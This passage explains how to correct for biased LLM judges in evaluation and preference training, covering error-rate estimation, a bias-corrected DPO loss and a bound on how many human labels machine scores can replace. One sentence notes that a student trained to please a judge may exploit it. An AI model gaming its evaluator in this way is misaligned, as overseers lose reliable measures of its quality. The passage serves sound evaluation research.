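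The two rates also have to be estimated from human labels, so they are uncertain. With 100 human verdicts in favour of each side and unlimited machine verdicts, the 95% interval around that 50% would run from about 41% to 59%. The 200 human verdicts alone would give a narrower interval, 43% to 57%, if they came from a random sample. The correction is more useful when a developer can apply the same estimates to several students. That requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, but training a student to score well with the judge may lower the judge's specificity on that student's answers, so it is safer to estimate both rates on the trained student's own answers.

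*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range when human labels are very scarce. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The basic version reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, as much as adding roughly 10% more human labels would. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

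The same idea works for training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, subtract the estimated bias from the DPO loss:

corrected loss = loss on machine-labelled pairs − (loss with machine labels − loss with human labels, on pairs with both)

The term in brackets is zero wherever the two labels match, so only the disagreements change the training. Xia and colleagues also reweight the human-labelled pairs if their responses came from a different model. On summaries, dialogue and writing with a given sentiment, their students came close to one trained entirely on human labels. Mixing a few human labels into the machine ones generally leaves the bias in place. A good score from a corrected student isn't evidence that the machine's labels agree with human ones, because the method is designed to compensate for disagreements.

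Some human labels collected for training cannot also be used to measure agreement. Xu and colleagues sent people the pairs that the machine had probably mislabelled, which is an efficient way to improve a dataset. The agreement rate on those pairs would be far lower than the rate for the whole dataset, so measuring the overall rate would require a separate random sample.

### How many human labels a judge can save

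There is a limit to what any such correction can achieve. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct. They prove that adding machine scores can multiply the effective number of human ones by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between human and machine scores on the same items. In the example with 300 human verdicts, ρ² is about 0.17, which gives a factor of 1.2. The paper also proves that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge matches the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets its task right. The factor is then at most two, so the judge can replace no more than half of the human labels, however many machine scores the developer collects.

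The theorem also applies to measuring how often a labeller agrees with people. Suppose the labeller matches people on 78% of preference pairs, and a developer hopes to save money by using a second judge that matches people on 75%. If a precise enough estimate would take 300 human-labelled pairs without the second judge, it will still take at least 150 with it.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If people approve 95% of a student's answers, a judge that approves 95% at random will match them on 90.5%. But its verdicts are unrelated to theirs, so the factor is 1, which means no saving.

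Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was often well below half in practice. With yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it never exceeded half.

A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could raise the limit to a factor of four. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The proof also assumes that the human-labelled items are a random sample and that the estimate has no bias. Better ways of choosing these items can help, but in the experiments they rarely raised the factor far above two.

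The limit applies to measuring an average, not to training, so it is consistent with Xu and colleagues' students doing well with few human labels. A developer may need few human labels to train a good student but still need at least half the usual number to show how well the machine's labels agree with people's.
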